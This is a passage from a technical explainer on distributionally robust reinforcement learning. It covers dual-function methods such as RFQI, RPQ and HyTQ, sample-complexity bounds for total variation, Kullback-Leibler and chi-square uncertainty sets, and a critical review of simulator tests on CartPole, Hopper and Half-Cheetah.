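At ρ = 0.1, the best outputs for the gamble are λ ≈ 9.25 and η ≈ 15.2. The three next states contribute about 8.30, 5.07 and −3.31, and their mean of 5.01 matches the earlier result. The exponential factors, which are the ratios of worst-case to nominal probabilities, are 0.64, 0.99 and 1.90. A well-trained dual network can therefore also be used to identify which outcomes the worst-case model makes more frequent.

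The exponential makes training sensitive to small values of λ. If λ were 1 instead of 9.25 and η stayed at 15.2, the factor for the next state worth 0 would be about 1.5 million, and one such transition would dominate a minibatch. The analysis assumes that the multipliers stay in a range where the loss is bounded, which for this set means keeping λ away from zero. Like the floor on u, this limit introduces error when the next state is nearly certain, because the best λ is then close to zero. If the next state is certain, a lower limit of λ₀ reduces the computed worst-case value by λ₀ρ.

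Another approach fixes λ, so there is no dual function to learn. According to *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the fact that, for a fixed λ, the worst Kullback-Leibler model has an explicit formula. An algorithm can then use regression to estimate the average of exp(−V/λ) given the state and action, and apply −λ log to the fitted function. The exponential maps high values to nearly equal numbers close to zero. With λ = 5, next states worth 90 and 100 become 0.000000015 and 0.000000002, so a small regression error hides the difference between them.

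### A fixed penalty in place of a radius

*Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* applies the same idea to a family of divergences. It fixes λ in advance as a penalty on the adversary's distance from P°, which leaves one multiplier, g, to learn. Its algorithm, robust φ-regularised fitted Q-iteration (RPQ), alternates two regressions, as RFQI does. It first fits g by minimising the mean of λf*((g − V)/λ) − g, where f* is the convex conjugate for the chosen divergence. It then fits the Q-function to the targets r + γ[g − λf*((g − V)/λ)]. Both steps use only plain averages, so the bias does not arise.

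For chi-square, when λ is large enough, the penalised worst case is the mean of V minus its variance divided by 4λ. With λ = 4.27, the gamble's penalised worst case is 6.8 − 14.56/17.1 = 5.95. Subtracting λδ = 0.85 gives 5.09, the worst case for a radius of 0.2.

That match holds only for this gamble. If the spread of next-state values were ten times smaller, a radius of 0.2 would lower the expectation by a tenth as much, 0.17 instead of 1.71. The fixed penalty would lower it by a hundredth as much, 0.0085 instead of 0.85. A penalty therefore mainly protects state-action pairs whose outcomes vary widely. A radius is the better choice for a user who believes that every transition probability may be off by a similar proportion.

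The paper notes that the penalty λ and the radius ρ are inversely related and that their exact relation is an open problem. For total variation, it uses λ = 1/ρ to compare its error bound with that of RFQI. This conversion can't hold in general, because doubling all rewards doubles the λ that matches a given radius. In the gamble, a radius of 0.2 corresponds to a λ of 10, while 1/ρ would give 5.

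RPQ needs three assumptions. First, the Q-function class must be nearly closed under the robust update for every g. Second, the dual class must contain a nearly optimal g for every Q-function. Third, the data must cover the states and actions that any policy would reach under any model within divergence 1/(λ(1 − γ)) of P°. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 4.27, this limit is 2.3, more than ten times the radius that this λ matched in the gamble. For total variation, coverage under P° alone is enough, but the analysis then requires a fail-state.

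### Linear transition models

In the factor models introduced earlier, also known as linear transition models, the features φ₁(s,a), …, φ_d(s,a) are the known weights of the d factors. If the factors vary separately, the dual needs only one η per factor, so d numbers replace a function of state and action.

With total variation sets and a lowest value of zero, an algorithm regresses min(V(s'), η) on the features for each trial value of η. The i-th coefficient estimates the average of this capped value under factor i. Subtracting ρη and maximising over η gives the worst-case value w_i for that factor. The regression inputs do not change with η, so the algorithm does the most computationally demanding part only once. The worst-case expectation for any state-action pair is Σ φ_i(s,a)w_i, which is linear in the features. If rewards are also linear in the features, the robust update always produces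 a linear function, so completeness holds by construction.

With Kullback-Leibler sets, the logarithm taken after the regression can also be undefined, because with limited data some coefficients may be zero or negative.

These simplifications depend on the uncertainty set as well as the model. Suppose a state-action pair is an equal mixture of the gamble and a certain successor worth 6.8, with ρ = 0.2. If each factor varies separately, the worst case is the average of 4.8 and 5.44, which is 5.12. If the total variation ball surrounds the pair's own distribution, the adversary can take all 0.2 of the probability from the state worth 10, and the worst case is 4.8. In the second case, the value is no longer linear in the features, even though the nominal model is. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* therefore needs a different form of rectangularity when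 it applies its method to linear models.

Mandal and colleagues use linear functions without assuming a linear transition model, so their method applies more widely. However, the three approximation errors remain in the bound.

### Adding new data to a fixed dataset

A fixed dataset may not contain the states that a newly learned policy visits. *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* therefore gives a second algorithm, HyTQ, which combines a fixed dataset with new transitions for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The new transitions also come from P°, so they fill gaps in coverage but give no information about the changed system.

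In each round, the algorithm runs the current greedy policy and adds one new transition per time step to the data. It then works backwards from the last time step. At each step, it fits a dual function and then a Q-function to all the data collected so far.

The offline data and the new data correct different errors. A policy can be poor because the Q-function undervalues the actions of the best robust policy or overvalues those of the current one. The offline data correct undervaluation, provided they cover what the best robust policy would do. The new data correct overvaluation, because the learner tends to take the actions it overvalues and so collects data on them. The offline data therefore need to cover only one good policy, while RPQ needs coverage of all policies. In exchange, the proof assumes that the errors have a low-dimensional "bilinear" structure, that the Q-function class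 is closed under the robust update, and that there is a fail-state.

HyTQ covers only a total variation penalty, which, as shown earlier, leaves no η to search for. The dual regression is unnecessary because g = λ is always optimal, so the algorithm amounts to hybrid FQI with next-state values capped at λ. Learning a dual function would be necessary for a total variation radius or for other divergences. According to the paper, its results should extend to a total variation radius, but for other divergences its analysis would need samples from the worst-case model or would give bounds that grow exponentially with the number of steps.

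### Learning online from the start

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* presents RFL-φ, an algorithm that needs no offline dataset. It starts with a class of candidate Q-functions. For each candidate, it fits a dual function to the data collected so far and uses that function to measure the candidate's squared error in the robust Bellman equation. It keeps the candidates whose error is close enough to the smallest. From these, it picks the one with the highest value at the start state, follows that candidate's greedy policy for one episode, and adds the transitions to the data.

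In RFQI, the dual function affects only the targets. In RFL-φ, it also determines which candidate Q-functions remain, and so influences which data the learner collects. If the dual function underestimates the worst case for the correct Q-function, that Q-function appears to violate the Bellman equation and may be discarded. The tolerance must be wide enough to prevent this, and a wider tolerance leads to more exploration.

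The guarantee depends on the robust Bellman-Eluder dimension instead of a coverage assumption. This dimension measures roughly how many different policies the learner may have to try before it can detect every remaining error in the Q-functions from their data. The other assumptions are completeness, a bounded dual loss, and a dual class that contains a nearly optimal function under the state-action distribution of every policy. RFQI needs the last condition only for the distribution of its dataset. The paper calls the dual-class condition mild because large networks can approximate any integrable function, but that does not show that training on limited data would find the approximation.

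The models in the uncertainty set must also assign positive probability only to next states that are possible under P°, since the learner can never observe the others. For total variation sets, this requires an additional assumption.

RFL-φ is mainly a tool for proofs because it needs a separate dual fit for every remaining candidate, and a neural network class contains infinitely many candidates. HyTQ needs only two regressions per time step in each round.

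### Several agents

With several agents, the next state depends on everyone's actions, and each agent has its own rewards. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* also gives each agent its own uncertainty set. Two agents can therefore plan for different worst-case models, although only one model can be real. The aim is an equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can improve its worst-case value by deviating alone.

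In every episode, the algorithm RoMEX-φ goes through all candidate joint policies. For each candidate and agent, it works backwards through the time steps, fitting a two-output dual function and then a value function. The dual function thus evaluates a fixed joint policy, with no maximum over next actions. The candidate's score for each agent is its estimated worst-case value minus a penalty for poor fit to the robust Bellman equation. These scores define a one-shot game among the agents, and an equilibrium solver picks the joint policy for the next episode.

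The analysis assumes completeness and a good dual function for every joint policy, a bounded dual loss, and access to the solver. Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general, but weaker equilibria, in which the agents may coordinate their choices, are easier to compute. The number of candidate joint policies is a larger obstacle. In one of the paper's tests, each of four agents sees one of ten contexts and chooses between two actions. Even if each agent chooses based only on its own context, there are 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) deterministic joint policies.

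The experiments therefore use a simpler method, in which the agents learn independently and use only total variation sets. Their dual network does not output multipliers. It estimates an upper bound g_max and a lower bound g_min on the next-state value, and the target subtracts ρ times the difference:

r + γ[V − ρ(g_max − g_min)]

In the gamble, this gives the correct 6.8 − 0.2 × 10 = 4.8, because the best outcome has a probability of 0.5 and the adversary can remove the full 0.2 of probability from it. At ρ = 0.8, the formula gives −1.2, although no outcome is worth less than 0. If next-state values vary continuously, the best value has almost no probability and the formula is too pessimistic at any positive radius, whereas the quantile that RFQI learns remains correct.

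In the experiments, widening the dual network's two hidden layers from 8 to 256 units cut the measured dual approximation error from 0.224 to 0.099, averaged over three random seeds. Even the wider network did not fit the dual exactly, although the task had only two steps.

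## Proven costs in samples and computation

With an accurate dual network, RFQI's targets are right on average, but this doesn't determine how much data the method needs or how errors in its two networks build up over many rounds. Panaganti and colleagues prove a bound that covers both for the version of RFQI that solves each regression exactly.

### The RFQI error bound

Let J(π) be the robust value of policy π, averaged over starting states. Let π* be the best robust policy and π_K the policy that RFQI returns after K rounds on N independent transitions. For any β between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − 2β:

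J(π*) − J(π_K) ≤ γ^K/(1 − γ)² + √C × (√(6ε_c) + γε_dual)/(1 − γ)² + 16/(ρ(1 − γ)³) × √(18C log(2|F||G|/β)/N)

F is the class of Q-functions and G the class of dual functions. The theorem assumes both are finite, so the logarithms of their sizes measure how flexible they are. C measures coverage, ε_c measures how far F is from complete, and ε_dual is the dual approximation error introduced earlier.

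The first term is the error from stopping after K rounds. At γ = 0.9, it falls below 0.1 after 66 rounds. The proof's steps actually give twice this term, which matches the bound from Ernst and colleagues for ordinary FQI with rewards of at most 1. Robustness therefore does not increase the number of rounds needed.

The second term comes from the limits of the two function classes, and more data does not reduce it. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects errors building up over rounds, and the other reflects the loss from acting on a wrong Q-function at every step. Even with perfect coverage (C = 1), a dual error of 0.1 adds 9 to the bound at γ = 0.9, where the highest possible value is 10, and 990 at γ = 0.99, where the highest possible value is 100. The guarantee is therefore informative only if both classes fit very closely.

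The third term is the sampling error, which halves when the dataset quadruples. If γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.2, C = 1 and β = 0.05, and each class contains e⁵⁰ functions, the term falls to 1 at about 12 trillion transitions. The bound shows how the data requirement scales, but it is not useful for choosing the size of a dataset.

Panaganti and colleagues compare this requirement with a 2019 result by Chen and Jiang for ordinary FQI. Leaving out constants and C, the two are

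- FQI: log|F| / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴)
- RFQI: log(|F||G|) / (ρ²ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

The RFQI figure is for a policy that loses at most ε/(1 − γ). For a loss of at most ε, the power of 1 − γ rises from four to six.

RFQI thus has two extra factors, the size of the dual class and 1/ρ². If the logarithm of a network class's size is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, the dual network used for Hopper adds only about 4% to the number of samples required for one Q-network. The 1/ρ² factor looks much worse, at 25 for ρ = 0.2 and 10,000 for ρ = 0.01.

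### Does a smaller radius need more data?

The factor 1/ρ² grows without bound as ρ approaches zero, but in that limit the robust problem becomes the ordinary one, which FQI solves without this factor. This suggests that the factor is an artifact of the proof.

In the proof, the radius ρ enters the denominator through bounds on the dual loss and the regression targets. Both bounds equal 5/(ρ(1 − γ)) and follow from allowing g to take values up to 2/(ρ(1 − γ)). But as shown earlier, the best η never exceeds the largest next-state value, which is at most 1/(1 − γ).

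If every function in G instead stays between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the dual loss and the targets also stay within 1/(1 − γ) in absolute value, whatever the radius, and the same proof gives a sampling term without ρ in the denominator. This restriction does not raise the minimum dual loss. Once g exceeds every possible next-state value, the loss rises by ρ for each further unit of g, so capping g at 1/(1 − γ) can only lower it. An implementation could apply the same cap to its dual network.

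Earlier results for small state spaces also differ on whether the sample requirement includes the factor 1/ρ², where ρ is the radius of the uncertainty set. Panaganti and colleagues give S²A/(ρ²ε²(1 − γ)⁴) as the known requirement for S states and A actions, citing two papers. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the factor for only one of them. The bound in the other, by Panaganti and Kalathil, is the same at every radius.

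### Coverage under the nominal model

The coverage assumption limits how often any policy can visit any state-action pair under P°. This frequency, with later visits discounted, may be at most √C times the pair's frequency in the data. If the data cover 100 pairs evenly and some policy can stay in one pair forever, √C is about 100. Because N grows with C, the data requirement rises by a factor of 10,000. The proof applies the assumption to the distribution at each time step, which is somewhat more demanding than the discounted version in the theorem.

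Because of the fail-state, the assumption needs to mention only P°, even though RFQI's policy must do well under other models. In the total variation ball, the worst model moves probability from good next states to the fail-state and makes no other state more likely than P° does. An error in the Q-function at an ordinary state therefore does no more harm in the worst model than under P°, and there is no error at the fail-state because its value is known. In the proof, this appears as a bound on worst-case expectations, which differ by at most E[|V₁ − V₂|] for two value functions V₁ and V₂ that are both zero at the fail-state.

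For total variation uncertainty sets, data coverage under the nominal dynamics P° is enough if the MDP has a fail-state. Without a fail-state, the adversary would move probability to the worst ordinary state, which might rarely appear in the data.

Other distances allow the worst model to visit bad states more often. For the gamble between 10, 6 and 0, the worst Kullback-Leibler model at radius 0.1 made the worst outcome 1.9 times as likely. If reaching a state takes ten such outcomes in a row, the worst model reaches it about 600 times as often as P° does. With these distances, RPQ therefore needs coverage under a family of models.

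Even nominal coverage is a strong requirement because it must hold for every policy, so records from a single careful operator would not meet it. RFQI needs this coverage because it picks the action with the highest estimate, which may be too high for an action that is rare in the data. An algorithm that lowers its estimates where data are scarce can work with data on only one good policy. In the robust problem, that policy may visit different states under different models, so the data must represent those states too. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 method of this kind by Blanchet and colleagues, who call the approach "double pessimism" and the condition "robust partial coverage". HyTQ, described in the previous section, instead fills gaps in the data with new transitions.

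### Completeness for every dual function

The theorem assumes that F is nearly complete under the exact robust update T_rob, with a mean squared error of at most ε_c. It also requires dual realizability, the earlier assumption that some g in G comes within ε_dual of the lowest dual loss.

The proof needs more than this. RFQI never regresses on T_rob Q. It regresses on targets computed with a fitted g, and the part of the proof that deals with least squares assumes that F can match the mean of these targets for every g in G. That does not follow from completeness under T_rob. If g exceeds every possible next-state value, for example, the mean target is

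r + γ(E[V] − ρg)

so F must be able to reproduce the shape of g itself. A very flexible dual class makes dual realizability easier to satisfy and this requirement harder. RPQ's analysis, which came two years later, states the stronger assumption explicitly.

Keeping the weaker assumption is possible, but it makes the guarantee worse. The fitted g is close to optimal, so its mean targets differ from T_rob Q by an average absolute error that shrinks as 1/√N. Least squares depends on the squared error, and the bound on the absolute error only guarantees that the root mean squared error shrinks as N^(−1/4). Halving the sampling error could then take 16 times as much data instead of four.

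### Matching bounds for small state spaces

The RFQI theorem is an upper bound, so it cannot show that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. Showing this requires a lower bound, a proof that no algorithm can succeed with fewer than a given number of samples.

Shi and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for small state spaces. Their algorithm draws the same number of next states for every state-action pair from a simulator of P°, estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and runs robust value iteration on the estimated model. For total variation sets, the total number of samples that it needs to come within ε of the best robust value in every state is

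SA / ((1 − γ)² × max(1 − γ, ρ) × ε²)

up to constants and logarithms. The lower bound has the same form, except at radii close to 1. The ordinary problem needs SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), so the robust problem never needs more. The two requirements are equal when ρ is below 1 − γ, and above that the robust one is smaller by a factor of ρ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2, this factor is 20. Earlier upper bounds grew with S² and earlier lower bounds with S, which left too wide a gap to tell whether robustness made learning harder.

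The lower bound comes from two MDPs that are hard to tell apart. State 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and, under P°, is never left. State 0 gives no reward. One of its two actions leads to state 1 with probability p and the other with probability p − Δ, and the two MDPs differ only in which action is better. Telling them apart takes about p/Δ² samples of each action. Shi and colleagues choose p close to max(1 − γ, ρ) and make Δ just large enough that choosing the wrong action lowers the value by about ε, which gives the number of samples in the formula. With a constant factor fewer samples, any algorithm fails on one of the two MDPs with probability at least 1/8.

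The result extends to recorded data if every state-action pair occurs with a frequency of at least μ_min, with 1/μ_min replacing SA. For 100 evenly covered pairs, 1/μ_min is 100, compared with a factor of 10,000 in the RFQI theorem. However, the algorithm must store a full table of transition probabilities.

### Why total variation sets can need fewer samples

Sampling errors in transition probabilities matter only if the next states differ in value. Total variation sets make the values of different states more alike, by the earlier bound for tasks of H steps and a similar bound for discounted tasks.

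Let M and m be the highest and lowest robust values of a policy. One model in the set goes to the lowest-value state with probability ρ at every step and otherwise follows P°. The worst case is no better than this model, and rewards are at most 1, so

M ≤ 1 + γ[(1 − ρ)M + ρm]

Subtracting m from both sides and using m ≥ 0 gives

M − m ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ))

At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2, the values of any two states differ by at most 4.8, compared with up to 100 in the ordinary problem. A good state gives only a short-lived advantage, because the adversary soon sends the system to the worst state from anywhere. Shi and colleagues use a slightly looser bound of 1/(γ × max(1 − γ, ρ)), which is 5.05 here.

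They also show how this range determines the number of samples needed. The accumulated sampling error grows with the square root of the range, so each state-action pair needs roughly the range divided by (1 − γ)²ε² samples. A range of 1/(1 − γ) gives the requirement for the ordinary problem, and a range of 1/ρ gives the requirement for the robust one.

The saving assumes the same ε in both problems. With a fail-state, no robust value in this example exceeds 4.8, so an error of 1 is a much larger share of the maximum value than in an ordinary problem with values up to 100.

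### Chi-square sets and rare transitions

Chi-square sets can make learning much harder. For a radius δ, Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound of SA(1 + δ)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). Their lower bound changes form with the radius:

| Chi-square radius | Lower bound on samples, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Below about 1 − γ | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Between about 1 − γ and 1/(1 − γ) | SAδ/((1 − γ)⁴(1 + δ)⁴ε²) |
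| Above about 1/(1 − γ) | SAδ/ε² |

At δ = 1, the upper and lower bounds match up to constant and logarithmic factors. Solving the robust problem then takes about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as solving the ordinary one, or about 100 times as many at γ = 0.99.

For larger radii, the bounds only partly settle the comparison. At the same γ, the lower bound exceeds the ordinary requirement up to a radius of about 5 and again above about a million. Between those radii, the ordinary requirement lies between the lower and upper bounds, so it is not known whether the robust problem needs more samples. The range above a million has little practical relevance, since a radius of 4 already lets the adversary put all the probability on the worst state in the gamble between 10, 6 and 0.

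A small example shows why chi-square sets need more data. A robot earns 1 per step until it falls, and nothing after that. With γ = 0.99 and a true 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step, its ordinary value is 99. The next table gives the values a planner would compute from 10,000 recorded steps containing zero, one or two falls. The radii are chosen so that all three robust values are 50 when the estimated chance of falling is correct.

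| Falls recorded | Ordinary value | Total variation, ρ = 0.01 | Kullback-Leibler, ρ = 0.037 | Chi-square, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 50.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 98.1 | 49.8 | 46.1 | 41.3 |

There is a 37% chance that the data contain no falls. In that case, the estimated chi-square and Kullback-Leibler sets contain no model with falls, and the robust value is too high by 50, while the ordinary value is off by 1. The full total variation ball allows falls even then, so the robust value for that set hardly changes.

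This example also reproduces the rates. With N records, the error in an estimated probability p is about √(p/N). In the ordinary problem, an error in the probability of falling changes the value by up to 1/(1 − γ)² times as much. The absolute error in p is small when falls are rare, so the hardest case has p near 1 − γ. Keeping the value error to ε then takes N ≈ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) records.

With a chi-square set of radius δ, the worst-case probability of falling is p + √(δp(1 − p)). When p is small, an error of √(p/N) in p causes an error of about ½√(δ/N) in the worst-case probability, which does not shrink as falls become rarer. The number of records needed is therefore about δ/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), up to a constant factor. For radii up to about 1, this has the same form as the lower bound.

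### Kullback-Leibler sets

The same calculation gives a more extreme result for Kullback-Leibler sets. For small probabilities, an adversary with radius ρ can raise the probability of falling from p to q if

q × (log(q/p) − 1) ≈ ρ

Suppose q = 1 − γ, which is enough to halve the robot's value. Solving for p gives

p ≈ (1 − γ) × exp(−1 − ρ/(1 − γ))

At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, p is about 1 in 6 million. A planner would need millions of records of this one state and action to distinguish a robot that never falls, which has a value of 100, from one with a robust value of 50. If a safer alternative had a value of 75, the planner would need at least that much data to choose the right action reliably.

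In the worst case, the number of samples needed with a Kullback-Leibler set therefore grows exponentially with ρ/(1 − γ). Assuming a minimum probability for every possible next state removes this growth from the bound, but the bound then depends on that minimum. Tasks without rare but disastrous transitions may need far fewer samples. However, users who choose a Kullback-Leibler set because of rare failures face the problems where the set's worst case is hardest to estimate.

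### Learning from one continuing run

Mandal and colleagues' chi-square method learns from a single run, using linear functions for the Q-values and both dual variables. To reach error ε, beyond its approximation errors, it needs a run whose length grows as ε⁻⁶, up to logarithms. Halving ε thus takes 64 times as many steps, compared with four times as many samples in the bounds from Shi and colleagues. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Shi and colleagues' bounds are for tabular problems with a simulator, a much easier setting.

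One possible explanation is the floor ℓ on the second dual variable u. The floor can lower the worst-case expectation by an amount proportional to ℓ, so ℓ must shrink in proportion to ε. The gradient with respect to u can be as large as a constant times 1/ℓ². Standard gradient methods need about G²/ε² steps when gradients have size G, which here gives ε⁻⁴/ε² = ε⁻⁶. If the next-state values always vary enough for a fixed floor to suffice, the same calculation gives only ε⁻² steps. Many of the steps may therefore be due to nearly certain transitions, which are common in simulated robots.

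### Regret when some states never appear

A learner that collects its own data also loses value by following poor policies while it learns. Its regret is the sum, over episodes, of the difference between the best robust value and the robust value of the policy it followed. The average loss per episode tends to zero if regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, but levels off above zero if regret grows in proportion to that number.

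The second outcome can happen in the earlier two-state task, where a learner that starts in the good state never sees the bad one. Suppose the bad state's two actions lead back to the good state with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, the best robust policy is worth 8.02 from the good state, and choosing the action with probability 0.3 in the bad state lowers this to 5.14.

The learner can only guess which action is better. It loses 1.44 per episode on average, so its expected regret after 1,000 episodes is about 1,440. More data from P° will not help. A tabular method with a simulator avoids the problem because the simulator can start in the bad state. This is one reason the sample sizes from Shi and colleagues do not apply to a learner that collects its own data.

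The available guarantees exclude such tasks by assuming a fail-state or, as in the regret bound for RFL-φ, by allowing only next states possible under P°. The second assumption removes states that the learner can never see, but some of the remaining states may still be so rare that finding them takes millions of episodes.

### Computing time for exact robust value iteration

A general-purpose solver would treat each inner problem as an optimisation over S probabilities, which would be slow for large S. Duality and sorting both make this much faster.

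With total variation sets, the solver can use the earlier procedure of moving probability from the best next states to the worst one. All state-action pairs share the same values V, so the solver can sort them once at the start of each sweep and then go through the sorted list for each pair. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, an ordinary sweep takes about 10 million multiplications. Sorting 1,000 values takes about 10,000 comparisons, and going through the lists takes a number of operations similar to the ordinary averages. A robust sweep therefore takes a small multiple of the operations in an ordinary one. Sorting separately for every pair would increase the computation by a factor of about 10.

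Kullback-Leibler uncertainty sets require a search over the dual variable λ for each state-action pair, and each trial value requires a pass over the next states. Halving the search interval 30 times narrows it by a factor of about a billion, so a sweep takes roughly 30 times as much computation as an ordinary one, plus the time to compute exponentials.

As shown earlier, robustness does not increase the number of sweeps. By the bound from Chi and colleagues, reducing an error of 100 to 0.01 at γ = 0.99 takes at most about 920 sweeps. With total variation and a fail-state, the robust operator converges faster. The worst model puts at least ρ of the probability on the fail-state, where two value functions cannot differ, so each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.2, 27 sweeps bring the error below 0.01.

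Shi and colleagues state a much smaller general number of sweeps, proportional to log(N/(1 − γ)). This appears to omit a factor of 1/(1 − γ) required by their own convergence bound, which is γ^t/(1 − γ) after t sweeps. The omission does not affect their sample sizes, which hold for any planning method that solves the estimated problem accurately enough.

### Sets rectangular by state and continuous states

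When the actions in a state share one budget for deviations, the solver can no longer treat them separately, because the adversary divides the budget among them to make the best action's value as low as possible. The solver guesses a level u, computes the smallest deviation that brings each action's value down to u, and adds up these deviations. If the sum is within the budget, the adversary can reach u, so the solver tries a lower level; otherwise it tries a higher one. Twenty steps locate the right level to within a millionth of the starting interval, so a sweep takes about 20 times as much computation as with separate budgets, or less if the solver stores partial sums.

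The gamble and the safer action, which always leads to a state worth 6.8, both have a nominal target of 7.12. Each 0.01 of total variation deviation lowers the gamble's target by 0.09 and the safer action's by 0.061. If the two actions share a budget of 0.2, the adversary can lower both targets to 6.39 by using 0.081 on the gamble and 0.119 on the safer action. With a separate budget of 0.2 for each, the better action is worth only 5.90. To guarantee 6.39, the policy must randomise, choosing the gamble about 40% of the time. The extra computation therefore gives a less cautious guarantee, but a method that picks the single action with the highest Q-value cannot achieve it.

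With continuous states there is no list of values to sort. Li and colleagues use sets that contain mixtures of a few simulator models, which keeps the inner problem simple for a fixed policy. The expected next value under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected values under the separate models, so one of those models always gives the lowest value. With three demand rates, a solver computes three averages instead of one and takes the smallest. If it estimates each average from 100 simulated next states, it needs 300 draws per evaluation and must also correct the minimum, which tends to be too low when the estimates are noisy.

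## Tests in simulators with changed parameters

Simulator tests directly measure how much reward a policy keeps if a joint stiffens or a motor weakens. The bounds in the previous section only limit the policy's loss under the worst model in a set.

### The design of the RFQI tests

Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on three tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of simulated control problems. In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The other two tasks, Hopper and Half-Cheetah, run in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. The recorded data came from three sources:

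- For CartPole, they trained a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common online method. They then recorded 100,000 transitions while the policy took a random action 30% of the time.
- For Hopper, they built a "mixed" dataset of a million transitions. They trained a policy with soft actor-critic, another online method, using experience from a robot whose actuators reached only 85% of their normal range. They again added 30% random actions while recording.
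- For Hopper and Half-Cheetah, they also used the "medium" datasets from D4RL, a public benchmark. Each contains a million transitions from a soft actor-critic policy whose training stopped early.

In each comparison, FQI and RFQI learned from the same dataset. Unlike FQI, RFQI also needed a radius and settings for its dual network. A grid search over five radii from 0.2 to 0.6 selected 0.5 for CartPole and Hopper and 0.3 for Half-Cheetah. The scores are total rewards per episode, averaged over 20 runs.

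### Changes under which RFQI kept more reward

On CartPole, RFQI earned 75% more than FQI when each action had a 40% chance of being perturbed. For the two robots, Panaganti and colleagues give these returns:

| Task and data | Change | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed | Foot-joint stiffness of 15 (nominal value 0) | About 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, D4RL | Joint damping changed by 30% | About 1,400 | 3,000 |
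| Half-Cheetah, D4RL | Joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | About 5,500 |

The Hopper differences are large. RFQI's return of 3,000 under changed damping was almost the same as on the unperturbed robot. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so a return of 1,400 may mean that the robot fell early under the FQI policy rather than hopped more slowly. Half-Cheetah episodes do not end after a fall, which may be one reason the difference there was only 28%.

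RFQI also did better on CartPole when the pushing force or pole length changed, and on Half-Cheetah when the actuator range of the back legs changed. On Hopper, RFQI did better with the mixed data when actions were perturbed or when the actuator range or leg-joint stiffness changed, and with the D4RL data when gravity or joint friction changed. In each of these Hopper tests, RFQI's return stayed nearly constant under small changes and declined more slowly than FQI's under larger ones.

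### Changes that did not separate the methods

On the D4RL benchmark datasets, RFQI and FQI performed about equally well on Hopper when the actuator range or thigh-joint stiffness changed, and on Half-Cheetah when the joint friction, front-leg joint damping, or back-leg joint damping changed. Counting front-leg and back-leg damping as separate parameters, RFQI did better than FQI on six parameters and no better on five.

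The type of physical change does not explain this split. The methods performed differently under changes in damping and joint friction on Hopper, but not on Half-Cheetah. Under changes in actuator range, they performed differently on Half-Cheetah's back legs and on Hopper with the mixed data, but not on Hopper with the D4RL data.

Panaganti and colleagues attribute the ties to the data. They note that robustness can depend on the dataset, as other researchers had found for ordinary offline learning, and that changing a parameter may make the problem very hard if the data represent that parameter poorly. They suggest robust methods that learn online as a remedy.

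The results for Hopper's actuator range support this explanation, because only the dataset differed between them. The practical version of RFQI is also restricted to actions similar to recorded ones, so a narrow dataset limits how far its policy can differ from FQI's. But the mixed data contain many random actions and also come from a policy trained with weaker actuators, and either feature could have produced the gain.

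Two policies can also score equally because a change hardly affects the task, so neither loses much performance, or because it makes the task nearly impossible, so both fail. A lack of suitable data could explain a tie in which both fail, but it is not needed to explain one in which neither loses much.

### Online learners as baselines

Panaganti and colleagues also compared RFQI with methods that learn by interacting with the simulator. On Hopper, they used TD3, an online method that stores up to a million of its own transitions and learns from them repeatedly. TD3 did well near the nominal model, and they call this unsurprising because it had access to online data. As the parameters moved further from their nominal values, TD3's return fell faster than RFQI's. A user who can train in a simulator and expects only small changes may therefore do at least as well with an ordinary online method.

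On CartPole, RFQI was more robust than a deep Q-network (DQN), the standard online method for tasks with a few discrete actions. It performed about as well as a "soft-robust" DQN, which is trained for good average performance over several models rather than under the worst one. This is a good result for RFQI, because the soft-robust DQN collected data from several models in the uncertainty set, while RFQI had records from the nominal model only. However, a user with an adjustable simulator would have gained nothing from RFQI on this task.

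On Hopper, RFQI outperformed a soft-robust version of DDPG, an online method for continuous actions. Panaganti and colleagues left soft-robust methods out of their other MuJoCo comparisons because those methods performed poorly there. A baseline that performs poorly across these tasks gives little information about what a well-tuned one would achieve.

FQI with a smaller discount factor would have been another useful control, since a total variation set has much the same effect when transitions are nearly deterministic.

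### Reasons for caution about the size of the gains

The bands around the published curves extend half a standard deviation to each side of the mean. For 20 independent runs, this is about 2.2 standard errors, so the bands are roughly as wide as 95% confidence intervals. The main text describes 20 "seeded runs", but the appendix captions describe averages over 20 episodes. If the episodes all came from one trained policy, the bands leave out the variation between training runs, which is often large in reinforcement learning.

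The grid search may also have favoured RFQI, which had five radii to choose from, while FQI had no radius to tune. If Panaganti and colleagues picked the radius by its score on the perturbed tests, some of the gain is luck. If all five radii were equally good, the best measured score would exceed the true score by about 1.2 standard deviations of the measurement error on average. Selection could therefore explain the 1,800-point difference at the changed foot stiffness only if that standard deviation were about 1,500, which is implausibly large for an average over 20 runs. But it could account for some of the smaller differences.

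A user must also choose the radius, but without access to the perturbed tests. Ideally, the experimenter would choose the radius using one set of changes, such as different values of gravity, and report results on another, such as different values of damping.

### Actuator reversals on a pendulum

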